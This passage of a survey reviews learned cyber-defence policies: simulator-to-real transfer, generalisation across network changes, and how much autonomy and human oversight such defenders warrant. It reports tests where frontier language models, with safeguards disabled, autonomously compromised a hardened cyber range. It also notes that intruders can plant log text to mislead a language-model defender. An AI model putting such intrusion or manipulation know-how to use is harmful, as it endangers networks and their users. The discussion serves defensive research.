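Eight copies allow 414,720 steps, but each 100-step episode needs a reset of 35 to 90 seconds, which lowers the total to about 350,000 to 390,000.

Three days is about 231 times shorter than 694 days, but little of that difference comes from a better algorithm. Using steps that are six times shorter and running eight copies at once accounts for a factor of 48, and training on fewer steps accounts for the remaining factor of about 4.8. With five-second steps and eight copies, two million steps would take about two weeks, not counting resets.

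However, with shorter steps, a policy would encounter fewer complete attacks in the same number of steps. A two-hour attack like the ones on Crate would last 1,440 steps of five seconds instead of 240 steps of 30 seconds.

None of these figures would apply to a production network, because an organisation has only one copy of its network and cannot keep resetting it. Even if it could, three days of training on that copy would involve about 500 attacks. Du and Kiekintveld warn that three days may not be enough for training in production.

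### Smaller emulated networks

Nyberg and colleagues found only a few other studies that both trained and tested learned responses on realistic networks, and all of those networks had fewer than ten hosts. One of the studies, by Iturbe and colleagues, used a small emulated network with a digital measurement system. Anh Tuan Le and colleagues, and later Kyriakopoulos and colleagues, used GNS3 to emulate five hosts, with MITRE's Caldera as the attacker. Their defenders receive as input a list of the attack steps completed so far and the defences already in place.

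Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer emulated four hosts and gave the defender seven types of action, mostly ways to disable a host or a network interface. Reaney, McLaughlin and Grant applied nearly the same method to a network that combines an aircraft's office and control systems. In both studies the defender receives totals for the whole network, such as the number of alerts. These totals make learning easier, but they don't show on which host alerts have risen, so the defender has little basis for choosing a host to disable.

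These studies are evidence that reinforcement learning can cope with the delays of real software when there are only a few machines to protect. Their networks are too small to show two problems. Episodes on a larger network may need many more training steps, because there are more hosts to act on. False alerts are also hard to judge on a small network, because even a poor detector raises few of them when there are so few healthy machines.

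### The British programme's claim

Researchers in the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which ran for four years until March 2025, reported in 2024 that autonomous defence was feasible on "real" representative networks. The programme counted high-fidelity simulations as representative environments, alongside emulations and realistic hardware, so the evidence for this claim varies widely in strength.

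The published evidence from the test on the rig with a small robot consists of the defender's responses to three stages of the attack: setting up a control channel, scanning the network and guessing passwords. The researchers judged all three responses suitable, partly because the defender blocked specific connections and left the hosts running. The test shows that a trained policy could receive alerts from real devices and act on them in time, but not how often it would choose a suitable response or what it would do during a week without attacks.

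Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* describes further tests near the end of the programme. Engineers moved the learned ship defenders, which began in the IPMSRL simulator, to a physical stand-in for the system that controls a Royal Navy ship's machinery. A layer of software between the defenders and the equipment helped to compensate for differences from the simulator. The company believes this was the first time anyone had deployed learned defenders on a military industrial control system. Another team installed the defender from the robot rig on a drone. Initial field trials showed that it could carry out responses on the drone, and more tests were to follow.

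Policies trained in the PrimAITE simulator also ran in an emulated environment called Imaginary Yak. The newsletter gives no success rate for this test or for the ship and drone tests, possibly because some of the work was classified. The tests show that engineers can connect a trained policy to realistic equipment, a necessary step that most simulator studies don't attempt.

The programme's most informative evaluation took place on PalisAIDE, a cyber range that models a military communications network. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) reports that three other organisations trained the defenders in PrimAITE and that QinetiQ independently tested the best one on the range. QinetiQ measured whether each type of user could meet their mission objectives in normal operation, under attack without a defender, and under attack with one. It also measured how much the defender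 interfered with the mission when there was no attack.

The Crate study's scores do not include that last measurement, which an organisation with mostly uneventful days would need. QinetiQ reports that the tests revealed differences in how the two environments were configured, and that more varied training could make the defenders more robust. But QinetiQ gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the defenders helped more than they hindered.

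### The American programme

DARPA (2022), the US military's advanced research agency, announced a similar programme, Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE). It aims to build a toolkit that creates realistic networks and uses reinforcement learning to train defenders against persistent, well-resourced attackers. DARPA also plans to release datasets from the toolkit as public benchmarks.

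Vanderbilt University leads one of the projects in DARPA's CASTLE programme, with a four-year grant of $6.89 million, according to *DARPA CASTLE*, a page by one of the researchers. A status report published on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, describes defenders built as behaviour trees, which are sets of checks that decide which action or component to run next. Some of the components in these defenders are learned. The team also developed a monitor that detects when observations no longer resemble those from training and switches to safer actions.

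The team used these methods to analyse the differences between CybORG's simulator and Vanderbilt's emulation of CAGE 2. The project met its milestones, according to the status report, but that does not show how well the defenders protected a network. No results for CASTLE as a whole appear to be public.

### Automated responses already in use

Some working networks already have software that isolates machines without waiting for a person. Companies use endpoint detection and response products to monitor their computers for attacks. Prinos and Brush report that the leading products now include automated components that act alongside or instead of the customer's own rules. Full automation is the default in Microsoft's Defender XDR.

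Prinos and Brush, who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, used their employer's automated attacker on an eight-machine test network to test how well language models could configure Defender. In early trials, alerts left over from previous attacks raised the machines' risk scores. Defender then locked user accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacker from stealing credentials and moving between machines, so several runs in a row produced almost no data. The researchers had to clear old alerts and release isolated machines after every experiment, and they could unlock the accounts only by hand.

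These are much the same actions that a defender takes in a gym, but the vendors do not disclose enough about their products to show whether a learned policy chooses them. A classifier drives Defender's decisions to lock accounts, according to Prinos and Brush, and customers cannot see how it reaches them. A classifier can learn to recognise an attack and trigger a fixed response without learning to weigh the harm from the attack against the disruption caused by the response. Reinforcement learning is meant to add that ability.

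Such products also complicate future tests of learned defenders. If a company adds a learned defender to a network that already runs Defender, and an attack fails, testers have to work out which one stopped it. Prinos and Brush found that Defender's automated behaviour changed during their evaluation, so even comparing the result with an earlier run might give the wrong answer.

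## Do learned defences hold when the network or the attacker changes?

Most learned defenders cannot run on a network with even one more host than they trained on. Just swapping two servers has tripled a defender's losses in a simulator. Newer policies can run on networks of any size and usually perform almost as well when the size changes, although nearly all the tests have taken place in simulators. A change of attacker is harder to prepare for. Defenders usually train against one or two fixed attack scripts, but by late 2026 general-purpose language models could break into a hardened network without following a script.

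### Why one extra host breaks a policy

Suppose a network has three hosts, and the defender receives two numbers for each: one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. The policy's input is a list of six numbers, x₁ to x₆. If the defender can restore or isolate each host, or wait, it has seven actions. Each unit in the first layer of the neural network computes a weighted sum:

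z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + b

A fourth host adds two inputs, x₇ and x₈, that the policy has no weights for, and two actions that it has no outputs for, so the program stops with an error. In CAGE 2, a fourteenth host would lengthen the input from 52 numbers to 56 and the list of actions from 145 to 156.

Designers can avoid the error by reserving empty places for hosts, as CAGE 4 does with its 16 places per zone. But if a place stays empty throughout training, its inputs are always zero, so training never adjusts their weights. When a host later fills that place, the policy processes its inputs using the random weights they started with.

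The order of the hosts matters too, because each weight belongs to a position in the list. If x₁ and x₂ describe a file server and x₅ and x₆ a printer, swapping them makes the policy respond to an alert on the printer as if it came from the file server. King and colleagues shuffled all the hosts in CAGE 2 and changed nothing else. The score of a policy with fixed positions fell from −57 to −1,951, about the same as choosing actions at random. The scores of two policies without fixed positions changed by less than 2%.

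Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* that trained attackers also often fail outside the networks they trained on. To isolate the cause, the researchers trained attackers in NetSecGame on five versions of one enterprise network that differed only in their IP addresses, then tested them on a sixth.

### Early tests on altered networks

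In 2022, *Beyond CAGE* tested six CAGE 2 entries on three altered versions of the network without retraining them. The first version swapped four user machines, the second swapped two enterprise servers, and the third gave the attacker extra routes from user machines to servers. These are the total scores over two attackers and three episode lengths for three of the entries:

| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
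|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 policies that vote | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One policy trained further on a series of settings | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| One tuned PPO policy | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

The voting defender took second place in the competition but lost about three times as many points after either swap. One likely reason is that each decoy suits a particular operating system, so the decoys it had learned to place on particular servers stopped working when the servers changed places. All three defenders still did far better than a hand-written rule that restores hosts, whose score of about −824 hardly changed between networks.

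The researchers argue that extra routes are a more realistic change than swapped hosts, because an organisation usually knows something about each machine but not every path between machines. If they are right, the results are more encouraging. But they acknowledge that even sophisticated organisations struggle to keep an accurate inventory.

*Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) trained defenders in Yawning Titan on invented networks and tested them on three layouts taken from a real computer network. The policies had fixed-size inputs, so each training network needed as many nodes as its test network. With 22 nodes, the defender's score was almost twice as good on the training network as on the realistic one. With 60 nodes, it fell from about −300 on the training network to about −1,000 on the realistic one, but with 55 nodes it improved from about −4,500 to about −1,500.

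Two of the three defenders scored clearly lower on the realistic networks, and the third had done little better than random actions on its training network. Acuto and colleagues' conclusion that policies transfer with "minimal loss of performance" is therefore too generous. The realistic networks were also much sparser. The one with 60 nodes had 62 connections, compared with 901 in training, so the scores before and after transfer don't measure equally difficult tasks.

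A learned defence can struggle on a large network even if the network doesn't change after training. Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, trained a separate policy for each of four attack graphs, with 20, 40, 60 and 80 attack steps. They compared each policy with a rule that switches on a defence when an alert reports a step that the defence would block. The learned policy outperformed the rule only on the smallest graph.

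One explanation the researchers give is that the policies choose actions at random from learned probabilities, and a defence in this simulator cannot be switched off once it is on. If a policy had a 1% chance of taking a needless action at each step, it would do so at least once in 12% of 13-step episodes and 45% of 60-step episodes. The researchers also used the same training settings for every graph, so better tuning might have helped on the larger ones.

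### Three ways to remove the fixed size

A graph neural network replaces the fixed list with a map of hosts and connections. King and colleagues' policies work roughly as follows:

1. Each host starts with a short list of numbers, hᵢ, that describes it.
2. The neural network averages each host's numbers with those of its neighbours and passes the result through a small layer: h′ᵢ = σ(W · mean(hⱼ) + b). The mean covers host i and its neighbours, and σ is a simple non-linear function. W and b are learned weights that every host shares.
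3. A second round of averaging brings in information from hosts two connections away.
4. Another shared layer turns each host's numbers into one score per action, and the policy converts all the scores into probabilities.

If a server with an alert, marked 1, has two quiet neighbours, each marked 0, the average across the three machines is 1/3. Connecting another quiet machine to the server lowers the average to 1/4, and the same weights produce the new machine's scores without retraining.

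With two rounds of averaging, though, a host's scores don't depend on anything three connections away. King and colleagues' better design therefore adds a summary of the whole network to each host's numbers. They use an average or a maximum for the summary because a sum can cause problems on a network much larger than the training network. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) uses graph attention, in which the policy learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

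Entity-based policies do without the map. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, describe each node in Yawning Titan by its vulnerability and whether an attacker holds it. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, combines information from all the nodes. One output chooses between restoring a node and making it less vulnerable. Another chooses the node, with probability

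P(i) = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where q is a list of d numbers that represents the defender and kᵢ is a list of the same length that represents node i. An extra node simply adds one more term to the sum.

A third remedy shortens the list of actions. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) introduces TERLA, which uses a graph neural network to compress a CAGE 4 zone into 70 numbers. The policy then picks one of five actions. It can do nothing, analyse the least compromised host, or act on the most compromised host by removing malware, restoring it or placing a decoy on it. A fixed rule finds the host by ranking those with both a suspicious process and a suspicious connection first, then those with only a suspicious process, then those with only a suspicious connection.

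The policy always has five choices, whether it protects 16 hosts or 48. But when several hosts show the same signs, the rule takes the first on the list, so it could choose a workstation over a server that the organisation needs more. Dudman and Bull point out that CAGE 4's observations contain no information that would help to prioritise hosts, and that the rule could use such information in environments that provide it.

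### How well the newer policies transfer

Symes Thompson and colleagues trained one policy each on random networks of 10, 20 and 40 nodes, then tested all three policies on 1,000 random networks of each size. They report the share of nodes that stayed safe. That share is naturally higher on a large network, because the attacker picks only one node per step. The same results, converted into the average number of compromised nodes, are:

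| Trained on | Tested on 10 nodes | Tested on 20 nodes | Tested on 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 20 nodes | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| 40 nodes | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Most policies defended networks of an unfamiliar size as well as the policy trained on that size. But on 40-node networks, the 20-node policy let the attacker hold nearly twice as many nodes as the 40-node policy did. The share of safe nodes was 95.5% instead of 97.6%, a drop the researchers call slight. In at least one episode on a 10-node network, the 40-node policy let the attacker hold more than eight nodes on average.

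These policies trained on a new random network in every episode. King and colleagues trained each of theirs on a single random network in Yawning Titan and tested it on 50 others of the same size. With 1 as a perfect score, their best design averaged 0.82 on 10 nodes, 0.56 on 20 and almost 1.00 on 40, compared with 0.17 to 0.30 for older designs. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, but the uneven results suggest that an architecture that can handle networks of different sizes does not guarantee a general policy, and varied training networks probably matter too.

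In CAGE 2, adding or removing one host had little effect on that design's performance, but adding eight user machines, which nearly doubled the attacker's opportunities, clearly worsened it. The flexibility lowered the score only slightly on the original network, where the policy scored −60.1 against −54.6 for the competition winner.

Dudman and Bull tested TERLA over 100 episodes of CAGE 4:

| Defender | Average score |
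|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,650 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Ordinary PPO, five policies | −2,825 |
| TERLA, five policies | −2,773 |
| TERLA, one policy used in all five positions | −2,048 |

The gap between ordinary PPO and five TERLA policies is well within the margin of error. The single TERLA policy did better, probably because it learned from every part of the network. It also acted in only 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for PPO. But TERLA waits for each action to finish and ordinary PPO does not, so some of the points PPO lost may have been deducted for Restore actions that the simulator never carried out.

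Dudman and Bull trained and tested TERLA's single policy in the same zones. Their result shows that one policy can protect zones of different sizes, but not that it can protect a network it has never encountered. TERLA is also not a strong defender by CAGE 4's standards. KEEP, which is also graph-based, loses less than a tenth as many points, so a policy can handle variable sizes without giving up performance.

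### Defenders trained against one or two scripts

A scripted attacker behaves in much the same way every time, and a defence policy can learn to exploit that. For example, B-line follows a fixed route, so a defender can place decoys where it will go next. The more closely a policy fits the script, the more its performance may drop when the attacker does something else.

*Beyond CAGE* tested this with a less efficient version of Meander that wastes turns attacking hosts it already controls but also returns to hosts it has lost. A defender that did nothing lost fewer points against the new attacker, −794 instead of −972. Five of the six learned defenders lost 11% to 65% more, but the differences in points were small. The voting defender scored −26.8 instead of −19.5, still far better than any simple rule.

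King and colleagues found a much larger failure when they slowed the attackers down. Their versions of B-line and Meander have a 50% chance of skipping each turn, as a cautious human intruder might. Against the slow Meander, the CAGE 2 winner selected the policy meant for B-line, and its losses rose by up to 1,982%. The graph-based policy lost about half as many points to the slow B-line as to the normal one, and did about as well against the slow Meander as against the normal one. The CAGE 4 audit found that a more aggressive attacker can be just as disruptive.

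Training against several scripts can help, but the choice of scripts matters. Nyberg and Johnson used four attackers that explore an attack graph in different ways. The policy trained against the breadth-first attacker, which finishes one layer of the graph before starting the next, did best against that attacker but significantly worse against the others. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, training on both CAGE 2 attackers improved a defender's worse result but weakened its better one.

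A more ambitious approach trains the attacker as well. The defender then looks for the policy π that does best against the strongest response ρ:

max over π of min over ρ of J(π, ρ)

where J is the defender's average score. A learning attacker can find weaknesses that nobody thought to put in a script. But each side keeps changing the other's task, so training can go round in circles. The defender learns to guard the mail server, the attacker switches to the file server, the defender follows, and the attacker switches back. Researchers can reduce this by keeping a pool of earlier attackers for the defender to practise against.

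According to *Beyond CAGE*, two earlier studies found that defenders trained with reinforcement learning did well against fixed attackers but worse against learned ones. One of these studies, by Hammar and Stadler, used a pool of opponents and still struggled to reach a stable policy. The pair later got more robust results by reducing the defender's task to deciding when to act. However, even a trained attacker can only combine the moves its simulator offers, so it can't discover a flaw that the programmers left out.

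### What attackers could do by late 2026

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported tests of three OpenAI language models that did not have this limitation. The tests used Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the designers did not deliberately build in a route to compromise the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design.

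Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login details for it. It had to gain administrative control of the research systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth ended by an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

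The models did their own security research during the attack, testing hypotheses and building tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also describes previously unknown flaws that the model found outside the range, in widely used software. The scripted attackers in CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 instead choose from a short list of attacks that the defender's observations were designed to reveal. A high score against them is therefore weak evidence that a defence would hold against an opponent that can invent an attack.

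The attacks also last much longer than the training episodes. At 30 seconds per step, a 15.4-hour attack takes 1,848 steps, whereas an episode on Crate has 240. If false alerts came as often as they do on Crate with simulated staff active, a defender would face about 670 during the attack. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,848 steps away counts for less than a hundred-millionth of its full value. Training would therefore give the defender almost no reason to disrupt users early to prevent a theft at the end, unless earlier stages of the attack also lowered its score.

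Zero Energy still differs from a real company in several ways, most of which Zorz lists:

- **Nobody responded.** The range had automated endpoint protection but no security team, and no person or AI system reacted to the attack.
- **The models had unusual advantages.** AISI switched off their safeguards. A misconfigured router also let them reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
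- **Some protections were missing.** A Windows feature that protects login details was off because it worked poorly on the range's virtual machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- **The network was small and tidy.** It had no cloud login services, real users or leftover old systems.

The first three probably made the attack easier. The fourth could have made it easier or harder, because a real company's old systems and careless users give an intruder more openings, while cloud services may add defences that the models would have to overcome. AISI's result shows that these models can break into a carefully designed network without help, but not how often they would succeed against an active defender. AISI says its earlier ranges also lacked active defenders, as well as defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

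Such models are too slow to replace scripts in training. At 15.4 hours each, 4,000 episodes would take seven years on one copy of the network and cost about $670,000. Du and Kiekintveld could fit about that many episodes into three days. But a hundred test runs would cost about $17,000, so researchers could train a defender against scripts and then test it against a capable model. They would need access to a version of the model without safeguards, and would have to strictly isolate the test network.

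### Language models as defenders

A language model can also defend a network. Because it reads text, it doesn't need a fixed list of numbers or menu of actions. It could identify which account opened a remote session, check the maintenance schedule, and reset one password instead of isolating a server. This could narrow the observation and action parts of the modelling gap.

CAGE 4 produces no real logs, so it cannot test most of this. The language-model defender that Castro and colleagues built there also could not wait for an earlier action to finish, so a poor score in such a test may reflect the interface as much as the model's judgement.

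The evidence from emulated networks is thin. Prinos and Brush tested how well language models could configure a security product, which is a different task from responding to an intrusion. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during attacks on cyber ranges, cutting the attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. Alias Robotics was describing its own technology. The percentages also do not account for disruption to users, so a defender that closed every port would score 0% too.

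The British government has begun trying frontier models in its own cyber defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the science ministry (DSIT) and the NCSC, warns that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of how the models perform. Trials on working systems could provide what simulators lack, particularly the ordinary activity of real staff.

Having a language model read raw logs leaves several problems unsolved. The learned policies in *Beyond CAGE* took between 0.3 and 28 milliseconds per decision, while a language model may need seconds or minutes to read the evidence and reason about it, and the intruder keeps working in the meantime. A busy network also produces more logs than a model can read in full, so somebody has to decide which entries to pass on, which brings back part of the observation problem. An intruder can also influence some of the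 text in those logs and may use it to mislead the model.

The reward problem also remains in a different form. A language model may not need a numerical reward to start work, but it needs instructions about what the organisation values. "Protect the network and avoid disruption" is too vague for the model to decide whether to lock 50 people out of their accounts on payday because one of those accounts might belong to an intruder.

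## How much authority should a trained policy be given?

The published tests justify letting a trained policy advise an organisation's staff. They could also support letting it cut off an unimportant machine for a few minutes without human approval, if it has first done well in a trial on that organisation's own network. They fall far short of justifying free use of every command, because showing that serious mistakes are rare would take thousands of test episodes, and the evaluation on Crate had 134. The main argument for giving a policy more freedom anyway is that some attacks do their damage before a person can respond.

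### Four levels of authority

In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) suggested a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars. The level for each action would depend on how complex the action is and how much harm an error would do. They left the thresholds for policymakers to set. They interviewed 23 experts for the study, a joint project of a British research centre and CSET in the United States. In June 2023 they knew of no autonomous defender in operational use.

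The NCSC's guidance on AI agents distinguishes three arrangements, according to the news site DIGIT: people approve each action beforehand, people watch and can step in, or nobody reviews what the agent does. For a network defender, it also matters which machines the policy can act on and whether staff can undo its actions. Together, these distinctions suggest four levels of authority.

If a policy can only give advice, it might recommend isolating a server, and an analyst decides whether to do so. A bad recommendation wastes the analyst's time or draws attention away from the real intruder. Advice is useful if analysts decide better or faster with it than without it, which gym scores don't measure. On Crate, people and policies defended the same network separately, but no group of people worked with a policy's recommendations, so this comparison is missing. Frazer-Nash (2025) described several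 concepts from the British ARCD programme as ready to support human defenders, although the programme aimed for "Full Auto" defence.

Action after approval means that the policy prepares a command, which runs only if a person agrees. A mistake that the person misses does as much harm as if the policy had acted alone, and a real attack continues while the request waits. An organisation would need to know how often its staff reject wrong proposals, how often they accept right ones, and how long they take to respond at night. The better policy on Crate acted in about 6% of its steps, so it would have sent an approver about 14 requests in each two-hour episode. Someone who gets that many requests, most of them prompted by false alerts, may stop reading them.

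The next level allows reversible action on low-value hosts, such as blocking a staff laptop for 15 minutes. One mistaken block interrupts one person's work and leads to a help desk call, but fifty at once could close an office. To justify this level, an organisation needs to measure the rate of needless actions on its own network over several ordinary weeks, including paydays and backup nights. It also needs to test, on an emulated copy of the network, that the block works and that staff can lift it. The list of low-value hosts has to change with the work, since a payroll clerk's laptop is not low-value on payday.

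Free action covers every command on every machine, including restoring servers and locking administrators' accounts. A mistake can do as much damage as an attack, since the policy could wrongly shut down whole systems, a step Co-op took deliberately in 2025. Before granting this much authority, an organisation would want strong evidence that serious failures are very rare.

### How many clean tests are enough?

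Suppose testers run 30 independent two-hour tests and see no serious failure, such as an outage of an essential server that the policy caused. If the true chance of failure is p per test, the chance of 30 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The tests therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about 10% per two-hour period. At that rate, a policy in continuous use would cause about 1.2 serious failures over the 12 periods in a day.

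A year contains 4,380 such periods. To bound the rate at one failure a year, testers need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/4,380) ≈ 13,100

clean tests. With half an hour for the network to settle before each one, as on Crate, that would take about 3.7 years on one copy of the network or nearly six months on eight. A single serious failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 20,800 tests.

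Even 13,100 clean tests would support the bound only for the attacks and users in them. The formula treats each test as a random draw from the conditions the policy will meet, but testers choose from the scripts they have. If 1% of real attacks use a method that no script contains, and the policy always fails against it, no number of these tests would reveal the failure. Repeating one scripted attack from one saved snapshot also adds much less information than the number of tests suggests. If the organisation replaces its payroll software or retrains the policy, the old results are for a different system from the one in use.

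### Is waiting for approval the greater risk?

Lohn and colleagues point out that a defender loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for a person at every step. They describe the wiper program HermeticWiper, which Russia launched the night before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Engineers analysed and named it within hours, but detection alone did not protect the victims, and it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later.

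Others expect the pressure to grow. In *Checkmate, cyber security?* (2023), the Dutch research organisation TNO predicted fully autonomous attacks at scale within five years. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack that Anthropic detected in September 2025 as the first documented case. In that attack, a language model directed ordinary break-in tools against several networks at once, with little human involvement. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) argues that the limited number of human defenders will soon be unable to respond fast enough, though the company develops autonomous defenders and so has an interest in that conclusion.

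Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made the clearest statement of the opposing case in September 2026. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's observation that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out the rest of Chismon's argument. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt may have no consequences for the attacker. Defensive work often has no such signal, and it takes place on the live systems the organisation is trying to protect, where a firewall rule can itself cause an outage by breaking a business function. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that defenders therefore cannot use AI as attackers do.

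Both sides can be right, about different alerts. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, D the damage an attacker would do while the policy waits for an answer, and C the cost of the action if the alert is false. If the person always answers correctly, acting at once is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × C

Suppose waiting for approval would let an attacker control the payroll server for ten minutes, a loss of 140 points on Crate's scale, and a needless block would last an hour and lose 300 points. The policy should then act without approval only if the alert is at least 68% likely to be genuine. If the attacker is about to encrypt the server, a loss of 10,000 points, the threshold falls to about 3%.

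People also make mistakes, which weakens the case for waiting for human approval. The British Library's staff, for example, checked the evidence, found nothing and unblocked the account. But many attacks leave time to ask a person. Lohn and colleagues note that copying large files takes a while and that even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardened network took 15.4 hours, and a ten-minute wait is about 1% of that time. However, an attacker can send out a stolen password in seconds.

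In September 2026 Martin reported that the expected surge in attacks had not yet appeared. Frontier models had, however, reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Organisations can close many of those openings without a learned defender. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, relays the NCSC's examples of what delays defenders, including the need for money to replace an old server and permission to change a firewall, neither of which a trained policy can grant.

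Chismon's point about responsibility does not depend on speed, but a person can take responsibility before an attack begins by approving a type of action and its limits. The NCSC itself is working towards more autonomy. Its planned Cyber Shield would use attacking and defending agents to find and counter weaknesses "without necessarily needing human intervention", according to Computer Weekly. Chismon acknowledges that making such actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for analysts, and judging each proposed use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

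### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**Limits on permitted actions.** A mask removes forbidden actions from the policy's menu:

π(a | o) = m(a) exp(z(a)) / Σ m(b) exp(z(b))

Here z(a) is the policy's score for action a after observation o, and m(a) is 1 if the action is permitted and 0 if not. Hicks and colleagues recommend masks mainly to avoid wasting training on actions that cannot work. Adding a mask after training can have odd effects. Suppose the policy would restore a server with probability 70%, isolate a laptop with 20% and wait with 10%. If the organisation forbids the restore, the same scores give isolating the laptop a probability of 67%, even if it is a poor substitute. It would be safer to train with the mask in place, or to turn a forbidden choice into a request for approval. The account that carries out the commands should also lack permission for forbidden actions, so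 that they remain blocked if a software fault bypasses the mask.

The simulated water plant provides some evidence that restricting a policy works, since BALLAST's safety check eliminated its violations of the plant's operating limits. A cap on the number of actions would also limit the damage from mistakes. On Crate's scale, a needless 15-minute block of a staff computer loses 75 points, so a cap of four blocks in two hours would limit that loss to 300. The better policy lost 4,157 points through its own actions against the Guided attacker with staff active. But a cap would also restrict useful responses, and an intruder who knew about it could use it up by setting off four harmless alerts first.

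**A trial run can log the policy's decisions without carrying them out.** The policy reads alerts from the production network and records what it would have done, and staff review the log. This exposes the policy to real users at no risk to them. On Crate, it could have revealed before the scored tests that false alerts were more frequent than in training. A year without a serious mistake would put an upper bound of about three a year on the rate of such mistakes. The trial would provide little evidence of how well the policy stops attacks, because few would occur. The log also becomes unreliable after the policy's first decision. If the policy would have isolated a server at 10:00, the alerts at 10:05 still come from a connected server, and the log omits any alerts that the isolation would have caused.

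**Detection of unfamiliar situations.** A monitor compares current observations with those from training and hands control to a person or a cautious fallback when they differ too much. The Vanderbilt team in DARPA's CASTLE programme built one, but its status report does not show how often the monitor is right. The threshold is hard to set. If 1% of normal observations exceed it, a defender that acts every 30 seconds would trigger the monitor about 29 times a day. A monitor that examined one observation at a time could also have missed the problem on Crate, where each false alert may have looked familiar to the policy but their frequency did not match its training. A new kind of attack may also trigger the monitor when a fast response matters most.

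Dotterrer and colleagues argue that staff need to know why a defender acted in order to judge whether to intervene, because a wrong action can disrupt friendly systems or open a gap for an attacker. In a poster, Frazer-Nash proposes tools that would let people probe what a learned defender has misunderstood. A fluent explanation of a bad decision could make staff less careful, so a useful test would compare how often they reject wrong proposals and accept right ones with and without an explanation.

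**Rollback.** Staff can lift a network block in seconds, but they cannot recover unsaved work from a machine that the policy has powered off. Undoing an action can also take longer than the action itself. When Microsoft's Defender locked accounts during Prinos and Brush's experiments, the researchers could unlock them only by hand. Saved snapshots make rollback easy on a cyber range, but returning a production database to that morning's snapshot would erase the day's orders. Staff also have to decide when it is safe to undo a response. At the British Library, they reversed a block too soon, even though reversing it was easy.

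### What researchers ask for before deployment

Hicks and colleagues recommend that developers first describe in writing the network, its critical assets, the likely attackers, the organisation's needs and the criteria for success, then check the simulator's observations, actions and outcomes against real software. To evaluate a policy, they recommend several independent training runs with different random seeds, and results reported with confidence intervals. Because average reward measures only how well the policy has learned to maximise that reward, they also want testers to record which hosts are attacked, how often and by what means, where the policy acts and how it divides its time among its actions.

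Such records help an organisation decide how much authority to give a policy, because it can grant permissions one action at a time. The winner of CAGE 2 used Remove for over half its actions, almost never in a situation where Remove would work. An organisation that saw this could withdraw permission for Remove alone. The guidelines are the considered advice of people who build these environments, and they do not set a pass mark for deployment.

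Vyas and colleagues drew up 25 criteria for judging whether defenders and their gyms are ready for real networks. They then applied them to 15 studies of defenders on custom-built networks. These are some of the results:

| Criterion for the defender | Studies that meet it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Plans a sequence of responses | 15 |
| Adapts when machines or subnets change | 9 |
| Keeps its performance from simulation to real use | 3 |
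| Trains against an autonomous attacker | 3 |
| Explains its decisions | 2 |
| Keeps learning after its initial training | 0 |
| Faces attacks on its own learning algorithm | 0 |

The winners of CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 also failed the table's criteria for real use, explanation, continued learning and attacks on the algorithm. But the table does not show how well a defender meets each criterion, and the review only covers work up to early 2025.

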